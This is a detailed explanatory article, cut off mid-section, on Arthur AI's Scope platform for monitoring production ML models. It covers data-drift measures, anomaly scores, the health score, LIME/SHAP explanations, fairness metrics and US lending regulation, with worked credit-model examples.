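# Arthur Scope: Arthur AI's platform for monitoring machine learning models in production

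## What Arthur Scope is and who it was built for

Arthur Scope is a software platform for monitoring machine learning models that companies have deployed. It was the first product of Arthur, a New York company also known as Arthur AI. Scope stores each model's input data and predictions, compares them with older data, and alerts the people in charge when accuracy drops or the data changes. It can also estimate why a model made a particular prediction and show whether results differ between groups, such as men and women. Arthur has since dropped the Scope name, but it still offers monitoring for ordinary predictive models within a newer platform aimed mostly at AI agents.

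A machine learning model can go wrong without the visible signs that most software gives when it fails, such as a page that doesn't load or an error message. For example, a bank might train a model on past borrowers to predict whether credit card applicants will default, and find that it works well on other past borrowers held back for testing. Then the economy changes, or the bank starts advertising to younger people, and the new applicants no longer resemble the old ones. The model still returns a probability for each of them, in the same format and at the same speed. The bank may learn that the probabilities are wrong only after it has lost money.

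SiliconANGLE reported in *Arthur.ai raises $42M to optimize AI applications’ accuracy* (2022) that data drift, a change in the data reaching a model, is a common cause of such declines. Arthur's chief executive, Adam Wenchel, gave the pandemic as an example in a December 2020 interview with AlleyWatch, *Arthur Raises $15M for its AI Monitoring Solution*. He said consumer habits had shifted so much that many models trained on historical data stopped working well. Wenchel had a commercial interest in making this point, but his explanation is plausible.

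Scope uses three terms throughout: inference, ground truth and reference dataset. Arthur's glossary defines an inference as one row of data, though elsewhere in machine learning the word usually means the act of running a model. For the credit model, an inference contains the applicant's details, the model's prediction and, if known, the true outcome. That outcome is the ground truth, which here is whether the applicant defaulted. It can arrive a year or more after the prediction, and it never arrives for applicants the bank turned down. The reference dataset is a sample, often the training data, that represents the applicants the model is expected to score. It must contain the model's input features, but predictions and true outcomes are optional. The bank can therefore monitor changes in its applicants from the first day, but it cannot measure accuracy until it has the ground truth.

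### Setting up a model

The customer first registers the model, typically through Arthur's Python library. Registration creates an object with a name, an input type (a table, for the credit model) and an output type (a choice between two classes, default or no default). The customer uses this object to send and retrieve data; it is separate from the model that makes the predictions. The customer also labels each column as an input, a prediction, a ground truth value or a "non-input" attribute. Non-input attributes are facts that the model never receives, such as an applicant's age, race or sex, but that the bank needs to compare results between groups.

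The bank then provides the reference dataset, the platform runs a validation check, and the bank saves the model. Arthur calls this whole procedure onboarding. The bank can then send inferences in batches or as a continuous stream, each with an identifier. When an outcome becomes known, the bank uses the identifier to add the ground truth to the stored inference. If the bank later retrains the model, it can register the new version in the same "model group", and the platform numbers the versions in order.

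Enrichments are Arthur's word for computations that the platform adds to the stored data, and the customer switches them on separately. Arthur's documentation for version 3.14.5 has five of them:

- anomaly detection, which scores how unlike the reference dataset an input is
- explainability, which scores how much each feature pushed a prediction up or down
- hot spots
- bias mitigation
- token likelihood, a measure for language models of how expected each generated word or word fragment was

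Explanations take more work than the others because the customer has to supply assets besides the data. The last step is to set alerts, which can go out by email or through PagerDuty and ServiceNow, services that companies use to call staff to a problem and track it.

The dashboard condenses all this into a health score from 0 to 100 for each model. Arthur averages performance, drift and the regularity with which data arrives over 30 days. For a classifier, performance means the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that were right with the share of real cases the model caught. Drift counts as one minus the average anomaly score. If the three parts weigh equally, a fall in F1 from 0.80 to 0.50, which could do a lender serious harm, lowers the health score by only 10 points. Regular data also raises the score of a model that performs badly. Arthur can't calculate F1 for recent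 applicants, because their outcomes aren't yet known.

### Which models, and where they run

Scope's main input types are tables, text and images. For each, the documentation covers models that choose between two classes, choose among several, or predict a number. Text models can also be language models that generate words one after another, and image models can be object detectors, which draw a box around each thing they find. Recommender systems that output a ranked list and time series models each have their own set-up guide. Arthur's public example projects give a fair idea of the intended range. One monitors a model of credit card default, another an object detector, and a third a classifier of medical transcripts.

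The models can run anywhere. Arthur describes the platform as "model- and infrastructure-agnostic", and Wenchel told AlleyWatch that this was a major difference from the big cloud providers' monitoring tools, since many companies have some models on Amazon's cloud, some on Microsoft's and others in their own data centres. Arthur sold Scope both as a cloud service and as software for the customer's own machines. The installation guides also cover "airgapped" clusters, which are groups of computers with no internet connection. That option matters to organisations that cannot let customer or patient records leave their own systems.

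### The company and the name

Wenchel traces the idea to an earlier job at the bank Capital One, deploying machine learning systems with no product on the market to monitor them. That worry "kept me awake at night", Wenchel said in a September 2022 interview with AlleyWatch, *Arthur Raises $42M to Ensure Enterprises are Using AI Models*. Wenchel founded Arthur with Liz O'Sullivan, John Dickerson and Keegan Hines.

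Sources differ on whether Arthur was founded in 2018 or 2019, but 2018 is better supported. Arthur (2020), a press release, gives 2018. Arthur's *We’ve Just Raised Our Series A, and the Journey is Just Beginning*, a post by the founders from the same month, puts the founding "two years ago". The 2019 date probably comes from the public launch in December of that year. The company raised $3.3 million in seed money in 2019, $15 million in December 2020 in a round led by Index Ventures, and $42 million in September 2022 in a round led by Acrew Capital and Greycroft, for a total of $60.3 million.

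During this time the product had no name of its own. The 2020 release and the 2022 interview call it the Arthur platform. The name "Scope" appears on Arthur's undated *Get Started* page, alongside three products for large language models: Shield, a kind of firewall; Bench, a tool for comparing models; and Chat, a chat system for company documents. The name therefore probably dates from 2023, when Arthur had several products to distinguish. Arthur did not use it for long, and its later *Observability* page offers the same functions under that title.

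### Why banks and health insurers came first

Wenchel told AlleyWatch in 2020 that healthcare and financial services were the early adopters because… of nothing more specific than being "regulated industries".

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave banks joint guidance on "model risk", the danger of losing money or making bad decisions because a model is wrong or someone misuses it. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's label. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also supervises banks, adopted it in 2017.

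The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), a later posting of that text, divides model checking into three parts. Experts first evaluate whether the model's design makes sense. Ongoing monitoring starts when the bank first uses the model for real business. Staff verify that the incoming data is still accurate and complete, compare the model with alternatives, and track when employees overrule it. Outcomes analysis then compares predictions with what happened. Where outcomes take years, the agencies wanted banks to add checks over shorter periods. They also expected banks to review every model at least once a year.

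Scope covers much of this. It checks incoming data against a reference, compares predictions with ground truth and keeps a record of both. It cannot provide expert judgement of a model's design, or the independent reviewers the agencies emphasize, who need enough authority to force a change. A bank could write its own monitoring scripts, but a shared platform saves a lot of work when there are hundreds of models.

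On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* confirms that the new letter supersedes it. The law firm Orrick notes in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the earlier text. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still includes ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis but puts less pressure on banks to do them. It drops the annual review, and how often a bank monitors a model now depends on the model's importance and the data available. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or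 violations of law that result from poor model management.

The new April guidance covers conventional models but not generative or agentic AI, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also makes clear. OCC (2026) has since published a separate framework for bank examiners that covers those systems. The credit model is conventional, so it falls under the April guidance. A large bank still has reason to monitor it, though the bank has less to fear from its supervisor if it doesn't.

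The evidence for healthcare is thinner. The *Observability* page has a testimonial from a customer who credits Arthur with showing that its "preventative care models are fair" and with catching drift before it becomes a problem. The customer mentions "members", which suggests a health insurer, but the quotation is anonymous.

### Who used it

Among the early customers, Truebill, a personal finance app, gives the most detail about how it used the platform. In Arthur's 2020 press release, Truebill's vice president for data, Chris Poirer, describes checking the status of many production models at a glance, diagnosing faults by looking into individual runs, and relying on custom alerts. Poirer gives no figures for accuracy or downtime, and vendors tend to publish favorable quotes in press releases. Humana, a large US health insurer, is listed as a customer in the release and in the founders'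 post, but neither includes details of which models it monitored or what it found.

There is even less information about Bloomberg and the US Air Force. AlleyWatch names both as users of Arthur's technology in the introduction to its 2020 interview but gives no details, so they could have done anything from running a short trial to using it daily. The 2022 interview includes a much more striking result, in which a financial services client cut operating expenses by $30 million and raised revenue from its models by $100 million. But the client is anonymous, and there is no explanation of how anyone separated the effect of monitoring from everything else the client did.

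Arthur's growth figures are company claims too. It reported 300% revenue growth over six months in 2020, and in 2022 an average rise in annual recurring revenue of 58% per quarter. Neither figure comes with a dollar amount, and a company with 17 employees, as Arthur was in December 2020, can quadruple its revenue from a small base. Its speed figures call for the same caution. SiliconANGLE reports that Arthur can handle up to 1 million "data operations" per second, while the product's listing on SourceForge, a software directory, gives 1 million "transactions" per second. These may differ, since storing one transaction may take several operations. A million transactions per second would be about 86 billion a day, far more than any credit card lender needs for its applications.

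### What replaced Scope

Arthur released the Arthur Engine, free open-source software for evaluating both generative and traditional models, on March 31, 2025, according to *Arthur Engine is like a fire alarm for your AI models* (Gülen, 2025). Arthur (2025) announced it together with a "major revamp" of its commercial product, by then called the Arthur Platform. Scope customers send inferences to the monitoring platform, whereas the Engine runs inside the customer's own systems and evaluates the data there.

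Arthur then turned to AI agents, programs that use language models to carry out tasks in several steps. In its review of 2025, Arthur describes the year as a move beyond traditional model monitoring. The review also reports that one customer, the security company Expel, cut the time it spent on monitoring machine learning by 50 percent. By late November 2026, Arthur's home page, *Secure and Govern Every Agent*, advertised tools to find and control agents and did not mention Scope. Arthur's current starter guide shows new users how to protect a chatbot from prompt injection, which is text written to override a chatbot's instructions.

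Arthur's newer software still supports conventional models. The company's page *Monitor, measure, and improve your tabular models* was still on its site in July 2026. *May 2026 Release Notes* (Nader, 2026) includes a February update that added artificial test data for card fraud, credit approval, loan amounts and house prices, all standard problems for tabular models. A bank looking for a monitor in late 2026 would find no product called Scope on Arthur's home page, but it could use the Arthur Platform or the free Engine for its credit model. Either one may compute drift, anomaly scores or explanations differently from Scope.

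## Detecting changes in data and losses of accuracy

A lender that monitors its credit model with Scope can watch for four kinds of change. Feature drift is a change in the model's inputs, such as a rise in the share of young applicants. Prediction drift is a change in its outputs, such as a rise in the share of people it rates as risky. Concept drift is a change in how inputs relate to true outcomes, for example when people with the same income and debts as before default more often. The fourth is a loss of accuracy, which the lender measures by comparing predictions with ground truth.

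Arthur's *Performance Metrics* recommends that teams whose ground truth arrives late, such as lenders, look at drift and anomaly scores. Using drift in place of accuracy only helps if accuracy tends to fall when drift rises.

### Drift in a single feature

By default, Scope compares recent inferences with the reference dataset. It can also compare this month's data with data from the same month last year, according to Arthur's *Basic Concepts*. Scope treats each category of a feature as a bin and divides a numerical feature, such as income, into as many bins as the customer chooses. It then calculates the share of each sample in each bin.

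Suppose 50% of the applicants in the reference dataset were employees, 30% were self-employed and 20% were retired, and the shares in production are now 40%, 30% and 30%. Arthur documents four measures of the difference between two such distributions. In the formulas, Pₖ is the reference share of bin k, Qₖ is the production share, and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Measure | Formula | Result here |
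| --- | --- | --- |
| Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) | Σ Pₖ × ln(Pₖ/Qₖ) | 0.0305 |
| Population stability index (PSI) | Σ (Pₖ − Qₖ) × ln(Pₖ/Qₖ) | 0.0629 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), with M = (P + Q)/2 | 0.0078 |
| Hellinger distance | (1/√2) × √(Σ (√Pₖ − √Qₖ)²) | 0.0885 |

The self-employed add nothing to the PSI because their share hasn't changed. Employees add (0.5 − 0.4) × ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.022, and retired people add (0.2 − 0.3) × ln(0.2/0.3), or about 0.041, so the PSI is about 0.063.

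KL divergence depends on the order of the samples. Swapping them changes the result from 0.0305 to 0.0324. PSI, which is popular in finance, adds these two values, so the order doesn't matter. Both measures fail when a bin is empty in one of the samples, because the formula then divides by zero or takes the logarithm of zero. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* reports that, in one set of simulations with automatic binning, PSI could be calculated in only 4 of 1,800 cases. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing each sample with the average of the two.

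A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.10 as little change and a PSI of 0.25 or more as a significant change. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, explains why these cut-offs have no statistical basis. Even without drift, chance pushes PSI above zero by an amount that depends on the number of bins and the sample sizes, n and m. In that case, PSI × nm/(n + m) follows a chi-squared distribution, which can be used to calculate how likely chance alone is to produce a given PSI. The rule of thumb treats a PSI of 0.063 as little change whatever the sample size, although chance alone would produce a value at least that high about one time in five with 100 applicants in each sample and less than once in a million times with 1,000 in each.

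Small samples cause the opposite problem. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on data that never drifted, with ten bins per feature and an alarm at a PSI of 0.2. Batches of 50 set off an alarm every day, batches of 100 on an average of 29 days, and batches of 200 on an average of 1.6 days. Ba's formula explains much of this, since it gives an average PSI of about 0.18 for 50 inferences in ten bins with no drift. A small lender that checks each day's applicants separately could get a false alarm nearly every day.

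### Significance tests and alert thresholds

Scope also offers two hypothesis tests, which take sample size into account. For categorical features it uses the chi-squared test, which Arthur prints as Σ (N_Qk − N_Pk)²/N_Pk, where N_Pk and N_Qk are the numbers of cases in bin k. For numerical features it uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, printed as sup (F_P(x) − F_Q(x)), where F(x) is the share of a sample at or below x and "sup" means the largest difference at any x. The printed formula omits the absolute value used in the standard test, so it would give zero if every applicant's income fell.

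Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed. Scope reports −log10(p), so a higher number means more drift, as with the other measures. On this scale, the conventional cut-off of p = 0.05 is about 1.3.

On a very large sample, these tests flag changes too small to matter. Suppose the share of employees falls from 50% to 49.5% and the share of retired people rises from 20% to 20.5%. With 10,000 applicants in each sample, the printed chi-squared formula gives 1.75, and −log10(p) is 0.38, well under the cut-off. With a million in each, the same shift gives 175, and −log10(p) is 38. The PSI is about 0.0002 for both sample sizes.

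The documented chi-squared formula also needs samples of equal size, because it uses raw counts. If a reference dataset of 10,000 employees and a batch of 1,000 both split 50/30/20, the formula compares 5,000 with 500, 3,000 with 300 and 2,000 with 200, and returns 8,100 even though the distributions are identical. Scope's software may rescale the counts first, but the documented formula doesn't include that step. Even with equal samples, the formula treats the reference dataset as exact, although it is also a sample. Ba calculates that, with five categories and equal samples, the same mistake with PSI raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 31%.

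One Scope request can cover up to 100 features. With a threshold of p = 0.05, about five of 100 features would appear to drift by chance even if none had changed.

Arthur's *Querying Data Drift* suggests the 1.3 cut-off for the tests. For the other measures, Scope can generate a threshold for each feature. Arthur's *Automating Data Drift Thresholding in Machine Learning Systems* describes an initial method that draws many simulated samples from the reference dataset and records the largest drift that occurs by chance. Repeating this for every feature and sample size was too slow, so Arthur derived a formula for the average drift to expect if production data still came from the reference distribution.

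The formula adjusts for sample size, which a fixed cut-off can't do, but a threshold set at the average would cause many false alerts because chance pushes a large share of unchanged samples above it. Arthur's PSI formula is an upper bound on the average, so it leaves some margin. One example in the documentation sets the threshold too high, at 2.96 for Jensen-Shannon divergence. That measure cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, so the alert would never go off. The number may be a placeholder, but customers should check their own thresholds before relying on them.

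### PSI in Arthur's newer platform

In Arthur's newer documentation, PSI is a custom metric that the customer sets up with a database query. Arthur's *Population Stability Index (PSI) Metrics* provides the query and repeats the 0.1 and 0.25 rules of thumb. The baseline can be a fixed dataset or the previous 30 days. A 30-day baseline is good for spotting a sudden jump, but it can hide a slow change because the baseline shifts along with the data.

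The published query wrongly leaves out any bin that has emptied, because it starts from the bins that contain current data. If retired people stopped applying altogether, the other two shares in the example would become 62.5% and 37.5%, and the query would return about 0.045, which counts as stable under the rule of thumb. Including the empty bin, with the tiny minimum share that the query already uses to avoid dividing by zero, would give about 2.5.

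The numerical version also divides the range between the lowest and highest reference values into bins of equal width. If one applicant in the reference dataset earned $10 million, nearly everyone else would fall in the first of ten bins, and the PSI would barely change even if ordinary incomes shifted.

### Anomaly scores for whole inputs

All of these measures treat one feature at a time. To assess an applicant's features together, Scope uses an Isolation Forest, a set of decision trees that it trains on the reference dataset. Each tree splits the applicants at a random cut-off on a random feature, then keeps splitting each group in the same way until every applicant is alone or the tree reaches its maximum depth. An applicant with very unusual details ends up alone after fewer splits than one who resembles many others. Scope then runs each new inference through the trees and calculates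 E(h), the average number of splits it passes through.

Arthur converts an inference's average path length, E(h), into an anomaly score, s = 2^(−E(h)/c(n)), where c(n) is the average path length for n data points. The standard formula for c(n) is 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n, where H(n − 1) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1). For n = 256, c is about 10.2, so an inference with an average path of 5 scores about 0.71, and one with an average path of 10.2 scores 0.5. Arthur regards scores very close to 1 as definite anomalies and scores below 0.5 as normal. According to Arthur's *Data Drift Metrics*, the average score over many inferences is Scope's only measure of multivariate drift, meaning drift in several features at once.

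Monitoring for text and image models relies on this score because their inputs don't have columns with a stable meaning. The top left pixel might be sky in one photograph and brick in the next, so PSI for that pixel is little help in detecting whether the photographs still show the same kinds of things.

For text and image models, *Data Drift Detection Part II* (Rao and Cheung, 2022), a post on Arthur's site, describes a different method. A pretrained neural network turns each text or image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A second network, an auto-encoder, learns to compress and rebuild the reference embeddings. It rebuilds unfamiliar embeddings badly, so the anomaly score is based on the rebuilding error. The score is the error's percentile rank among reference examples that Arthur kept out of training. A score of 0.9 means the error was larger than for 90% of those examples.

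Rao and Cheung tested the method by training it on one category and adding examples from another. They measured the results by AUC, which here is the chance that an unfamiliar example scores higher than a familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.804 for planes and ships, 0.996 for planes and birds, and 0.83 on average across pairs of news topics. These are good results for a method that needs no labels, but most models' inputs change much less abruptly than from planes to birds. When all the images are nearly identical, as in quality checks, Arthur's *Anomaly Detection* recommends using the raw error instead of the rank.

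### Two hard cases

Suppose high earners used to ask for high credit limits and low earners for low ones, and then the pattern reverses. Half of the applicants are still high earners, and half of the requests are still large, so PSI is zero for both features even though incomes and requested limits are now paired differently. The Isolation Forest is more likely to detect this change, because a low earner who asks for a high limit falls in a sparse part of the reference data and takes fewer splits to isolate. It is less useful if income and requested limit were unrelated at first and later became linked. Most new applicants would still resemble someone in the reference data, and the average score might barely change.

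*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested a related case by changing how one variable depended on another. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test found no significant shift at any stage. Jensen-Shannon divergence gave occasional alerts, but it also gave them before the change. A monitor that combined several features using principal component analysis gave no alerts. The experiment did not include an Isolation Forest, but it shows that a multivariate monitor can miss a change in how features relate.

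The other case is pure concept drift. Applicants look the same as before, but rents have risen, and people with the same recorded income and debts now default twice as often. Feature drift and anomaly scores don't change because the inputs are the same, and prediction drift doesn't change because a fixed model returns the same predictions for the same inputs. Arthur describes prediction drift as a common proxy for concept drift when there is no ground truth, but it can't detect this change. The lender can detect it only from ground truth, so it has to wait for some of the loans to go bad.

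### How well drift predicts lost accuracy

Recent research gives little reason to treat a drift alert as a sign that the model has got worse. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) trained a fraud classifier on data from one period and tested it on later ones. The inputs shifted, but performance did not fall by a statistically significant amount. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, also notes that detected shifts may not affect performance. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) explains that single-feature tests do not account for the model, so they can react strongly to a feature that hardly affects its predictions. Scope partly addresses this by plotting drift against feature importance, a measure of how much each feature affects the predictions.

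*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones by checking how much predictive models disagree on the new data. The method raised few false alarms under harmless shifts and worked on a large hospital dataset. It is more useful than a plain drift alert, but no method without ground truth can detect the rising defaults in the rent example, where the inputs haven't changed.

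Even a measured rise in errors does not prove concept drift, which is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. *What Changed?* (2026) tested detectors that track a model's errors on artificial data streams, and they gave alarms even when only the inputs had shifted. One possible reason is that the model was getting more of the kinds of cases it had always predicted poorly. A lender that sees its model's error rate rise should therefore find out which applicants account for the increase before retraining the model. ADWIN, one of the detectors tested, also missed 60% of the real changes in one group of streams.

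### Measuring accuracy and finding weak spots

Once outcomes arrive, Scope can measure performance directly. For classifiers, Arthur's *Model Metric Definitions* includes accuracy, precision (the share of flagged cases that were real), recall (the share of real cases that the model flagged) and F1, which combines precision and recall. For models that predict a number, it includes the mean absolute error and the root mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight.

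Suppose 50 of 1,000 borrowers default, and the model flags 60 people, 30 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 95%, its precision 50% and its recall 60%. F1 is TP/(TP + 0.5 × (FP + FN)), where TP is the number of correctly flagged cases, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed cases. Here it is 30/55, or about 0.55. A model that flagged nobody would also have an accuracy of 95%, but its F1 would be zero. Arthur prints an F1 formula that lacks a factor of 2 and would give half the correct value.

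Scope's Hotspots feature searches for groups of cases in which a model is less accurate, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't show. According to Arthur's *Hotspots*, the software labels each prediction as right or wrong and trains a decision tree to separate the two. Scope calculates the model's accuracy in each group, or node, that the tree creates. It then searches down from the top and stops along each branch at the first node with accuracy below the customer's threshold. In Arthur's example, the model is 70% accurate when a variable X is below 1,000. With a threshold of 71%, Scope returns that node as a hotspot and ignores the nodes below it.

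Stopping the search early keeps the list short but can hide where the errors are concentrated. For example, suppose the 70% node has 200 inferences and splits into 100 with an accuracy of 40% and 100 with no mistakes. With a threshold of 71%, the search returns all 200, while a threshold of 50% returns only the 100 with low accuracy. If the model's overall accuracy is 68%, a threshold of 71% stops the search at the top and returns the entire dataset as a hotspot.

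Scope's interface is more limited than the method. According to Arthur's *Hot Spots*, it only displays groups with an accuracy below 40%, which is worse than random guessing between two classes, so the 70% node would not appear. The feature works only for classifiers that use tabular data, allows up to seven rules per group, and builds a new tree for each batch or every seven days. It also needs ground truth, so it can't build a tree for last week's credit applicants until their outcomes are known.

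### The health score

The health score on Scope's dashboard combines performance, drift and how regularly data arrives. Scores from 0 to 32 are red, 33 to 65 yellow and 66 to 100 green. Scope calculates each part every hour. For models that predict a number, the performance part uses one minus a normalized average error instead of F1. The regularity part depends on how much the time between deliveries and the amount of data vary.

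A typical inference has an anomaly score of about 0.5, so the drift part, which is one minus the average score, stays near 0.5 even when nothing has drifted. The percentile ranks for text and images also average about 0.5 on unchanged data.

Arthur does not state how it weights the three parts. If they count equally and perfectly regular data gets the maximum score, a flawless classifier would score only about 83. One with an F1 of 0.48 would score 66, which is green, and one with an F1 of zero, which catches no defaults, would score 50, which is yellow. The 30-day average also makes the score slow to fall. If F1 dropped from 0.8 to zero, the score would fall by less than 3 points in the first three days. A lender would do better to set alerts on F1 and on drift in its most important features than to wait for the color to change.

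Fairness has no part in the score. A credit model can stay green while it wrongly rejects far more women than men.

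## Explaining predictions and comparing groups

When the credit model turns someone down, the lender may want to know which of the applicant's details led to the decision. Scope's local explanations give each feature a score for how far it pushed one prediction up or down. According to Arthur's *Explainability*, Scope calculates these scores with two open-source methods: LIME, which works for tables, text and images, and SHAP, which Scope offers only for tables. Scope does not offer explanations for object detectors or for language models that generate text.

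### How LIME and SHAP score features

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", makes many altered copies of an applicant's details and runs the model on each one. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the real applicant. The formula's coefficients are the scores. For text and images, LIME makes the copies by removing words or blanking out image segments.

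SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It starts from a typical prediction and adds the applicant's features one at a time. Each feature's score is the average change it causes over all possible orders. Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance of default for a typical applicant, 20% for someone with a late payment, 15% for someone with a low income, and 45% for someone with both. The late payment adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so it scores 20. The low income adds 5 or 25 points and scores 15. The two scores add up to 35 points, the gap between 10% and 45%.

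LIME can give different scores for the same model, depending on how much it discounts copies that differ from the applicant. In a simplified version where each feature is either present or absent, halving a copy's weight for each changed feature gives the late payment 23 points and the low income 18. Cutting the weight to a tenth for each changed feature gives 28 and 23. The results differ because a late payment matters more to this model when income is low, and a single number per feature can't represent that.

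Both methods need predictions for hypothetical applicants, but the lender's stored inferences cover only real ones, so Scope has to run the model itself. Arthur's *Assets Required For Explainability* lists what the customer must supply: the saved model, the software packages it needs, about 50 to 100 rows of data similar to the training data, and a Python script with a "predict" function. That function must take raw inputs, do any processing the lender does before the data reaches the model, and return probabilities. The lender also has to update the saved model after each retraining, or the scores will explain a model it no longer uses.

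By default, Scope explains a prediction with LIME, which runs the model on 2,000 altered copies of the input. A lender with 10,000 applicants a day would need 20 million extra model runs to explain every prediction. To save computing time, the lender can explain only a share of predictions or request explanations one by one.

### How reliable the scores are

The altered copies are random, so the same applicant can get slightly different scores on two runs. Arthur recommends at least 100 copies and warns that smaller samples may be "less robust", but doesn't say how much the scores vary. Sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so going from 2,000 copies to 100 would make it about 4.5 times as large. SHAP has a similar problem because 23 features have about 8.4 million combinations, so in practice the software tests only a sample of them.

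Using more copies doesn't help if the copies are unrealistic. The inputs to Arthur's example credit model include six monthly bill amounts, which tend to be similar for a real customer. In their standard forms, LIME and SHAP vary features independently, so they can create a customer whose bill jumps from $200 to $9,000 and back. The model may never have seen such a customer in training, but its predictions for invented customers still affect the scores. A dishonest lender could exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real applicants but applies a harmless rule to inputs that look artificial, so that the explanations mostly describe the harmless rule.

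The scores are still useful for finding faults. In one of Arthur's examples, a classifier files a urology note under consultations, and the highest-scoring words give a clue to why. Before relying on such a clue, a customer should repeat the explanation to see whether the same features rank highest, then alter those features and check that the prediction changes.

Scope's "what if" tool makes the second check easy. A user opens an inference, edits any feature, and gets the new predicted probabilities and scores. For example, the lender could replace a late payment with one made on time. The tool shows how the prediction would change, but not whether the real borrower would be more likely to repay.

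### Importance across the whole model

Scope calculates a feature's global importance by averaging the absolute values of its local scores. If credit limit raises one prediction by 0.3 and lowers another by 0.3, its global importance across the two is 0.3. A plain average would be zero and make the feature look irrelevant, but the average of absolute values doesn't show whether the feature raises or lowers predictions.

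In the example credit model in Arthur's *Querying Explainability*, the latest month's repayment status has an importance of 0.093, more than three times that of the next most important feature, an earlier month's status. Age scores 0.0044 and sex 0.0012. Taking absolute values also turns random error into apparent importance. If sex had no effect at all, but its local scores had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.0015, its global importance would still be about 0.0012.

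Scope plots these averages as the importance values in its chart of drift against importance. A shift in repayment status deserves attention before an equally large shift in a feature the model barely uses. Customers can also compare importance between groups, such as men and women or people under and over 40.

A model can produce different results for men and women even when sex has low feature importance, because other features can act as proxies. Arthur's glossary gives the example of zip codes, which are closely tied to race in most US cities. The Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can also be proxies, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

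### Giving applicants a reason

US lenders also have a legal reason to want explanations. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that denies credit to tell the applicant the specific principal reasons. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, issued guidance in 2022 stating that this requirement applies even if the lender uses a complex algorithm. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew that document in May 2025, along with a later one on sample forms for denial notices.

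The duty comes from the law and the regulation, so it still applies after the withdrawal. In April 2026, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) revised other parts of the regulation. Critics want regulators to press lenders harder. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the advocacy group Better Markets faulted the OCC's new AI framework for not addressing models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason.

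To turn local scores into a denial notice, the lender would select the features that contributed most to the prediction of default and describe them in plain words. If two features have nearly equal scores, random error could determine which one appears in the letter, so two identical applicants might get different reasons. The lender should at least keep the scores it used and check that the top reasons stay the same when it repeats the calculation.

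Colorado will require more from January 1, 2027. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data AI used to deny them a loan, and let them correct mistakes. Stored inferences would help banks show this data, but a list of LIME scores would not meet the requirement. The state has also adopted rules that cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

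### Three definitions of fairness

Arthur defines three common standards for comparing a model's results between groups. In the lending examples below, a positive prediction means the model predicts that the applicant will repay, and the lender approves the loan.

- **Demographic parity** compares approval rates, P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g), where Ŷ is the prediction and G is the group.
- **Equal opportunity** compares true positive rates, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g), where Y is the true outcome. For a lender, this is the share of people who would repay that it approves.
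- **Equalized odds** compares both true positive rates and false positive rates. The false positive rate is the share of people who would not repay that the lender approves.

These standards can conflict. Suppose 50 of 100 loan applicants in group A would repay, and 30 of 100 in group B. A perfect model approves exactly those people. If the lender must instead approve 40% of each group, it has to reject ten people in group A who would repay and approve ten in group B who would not, even if it ranks applicants perfectly.

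| | Approval rate, A and B | True positive rate, A and B | False positive rate, A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect model | 50% and 30% | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| 40% approved in each group | 40% and 40% | 0.8 and 1 | 0 and 0.14 |

The perfect model meets equal opportunity and equalized odds but fails demographic parity. It also fails the "80% rule", a rule of thumb that each group's approval rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Group B's rate of 30% is only 60% of group A's 50%. Arthur advises against relying on that rule. Whether the perfect model is fair depends partly on why fewer people in group B would repay. If the reason is past discrimination in pay, an accurate model perpetuates the effects of that discrimination.

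Arthur's glossary suggests one way to measure equalized odds, which is to add each group's true positive rate to its true negative rate (the share of actual negatives that the model labels negative) and compare the totals. The totals can match even when the groups' rates differ widely. For example, a group with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a true negative rate of 0.7 has the same total, 1.6, as a group with rates of 0.7 and 0.9.

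### What Scope's fairness tools can measure

The customer must choose the attributes to compare and supply their values, because Scope does not infer anyone's sex or race. Arthur's *Bias Monitoring* explains that customers can divide a numeric attribute such as age into brackets.

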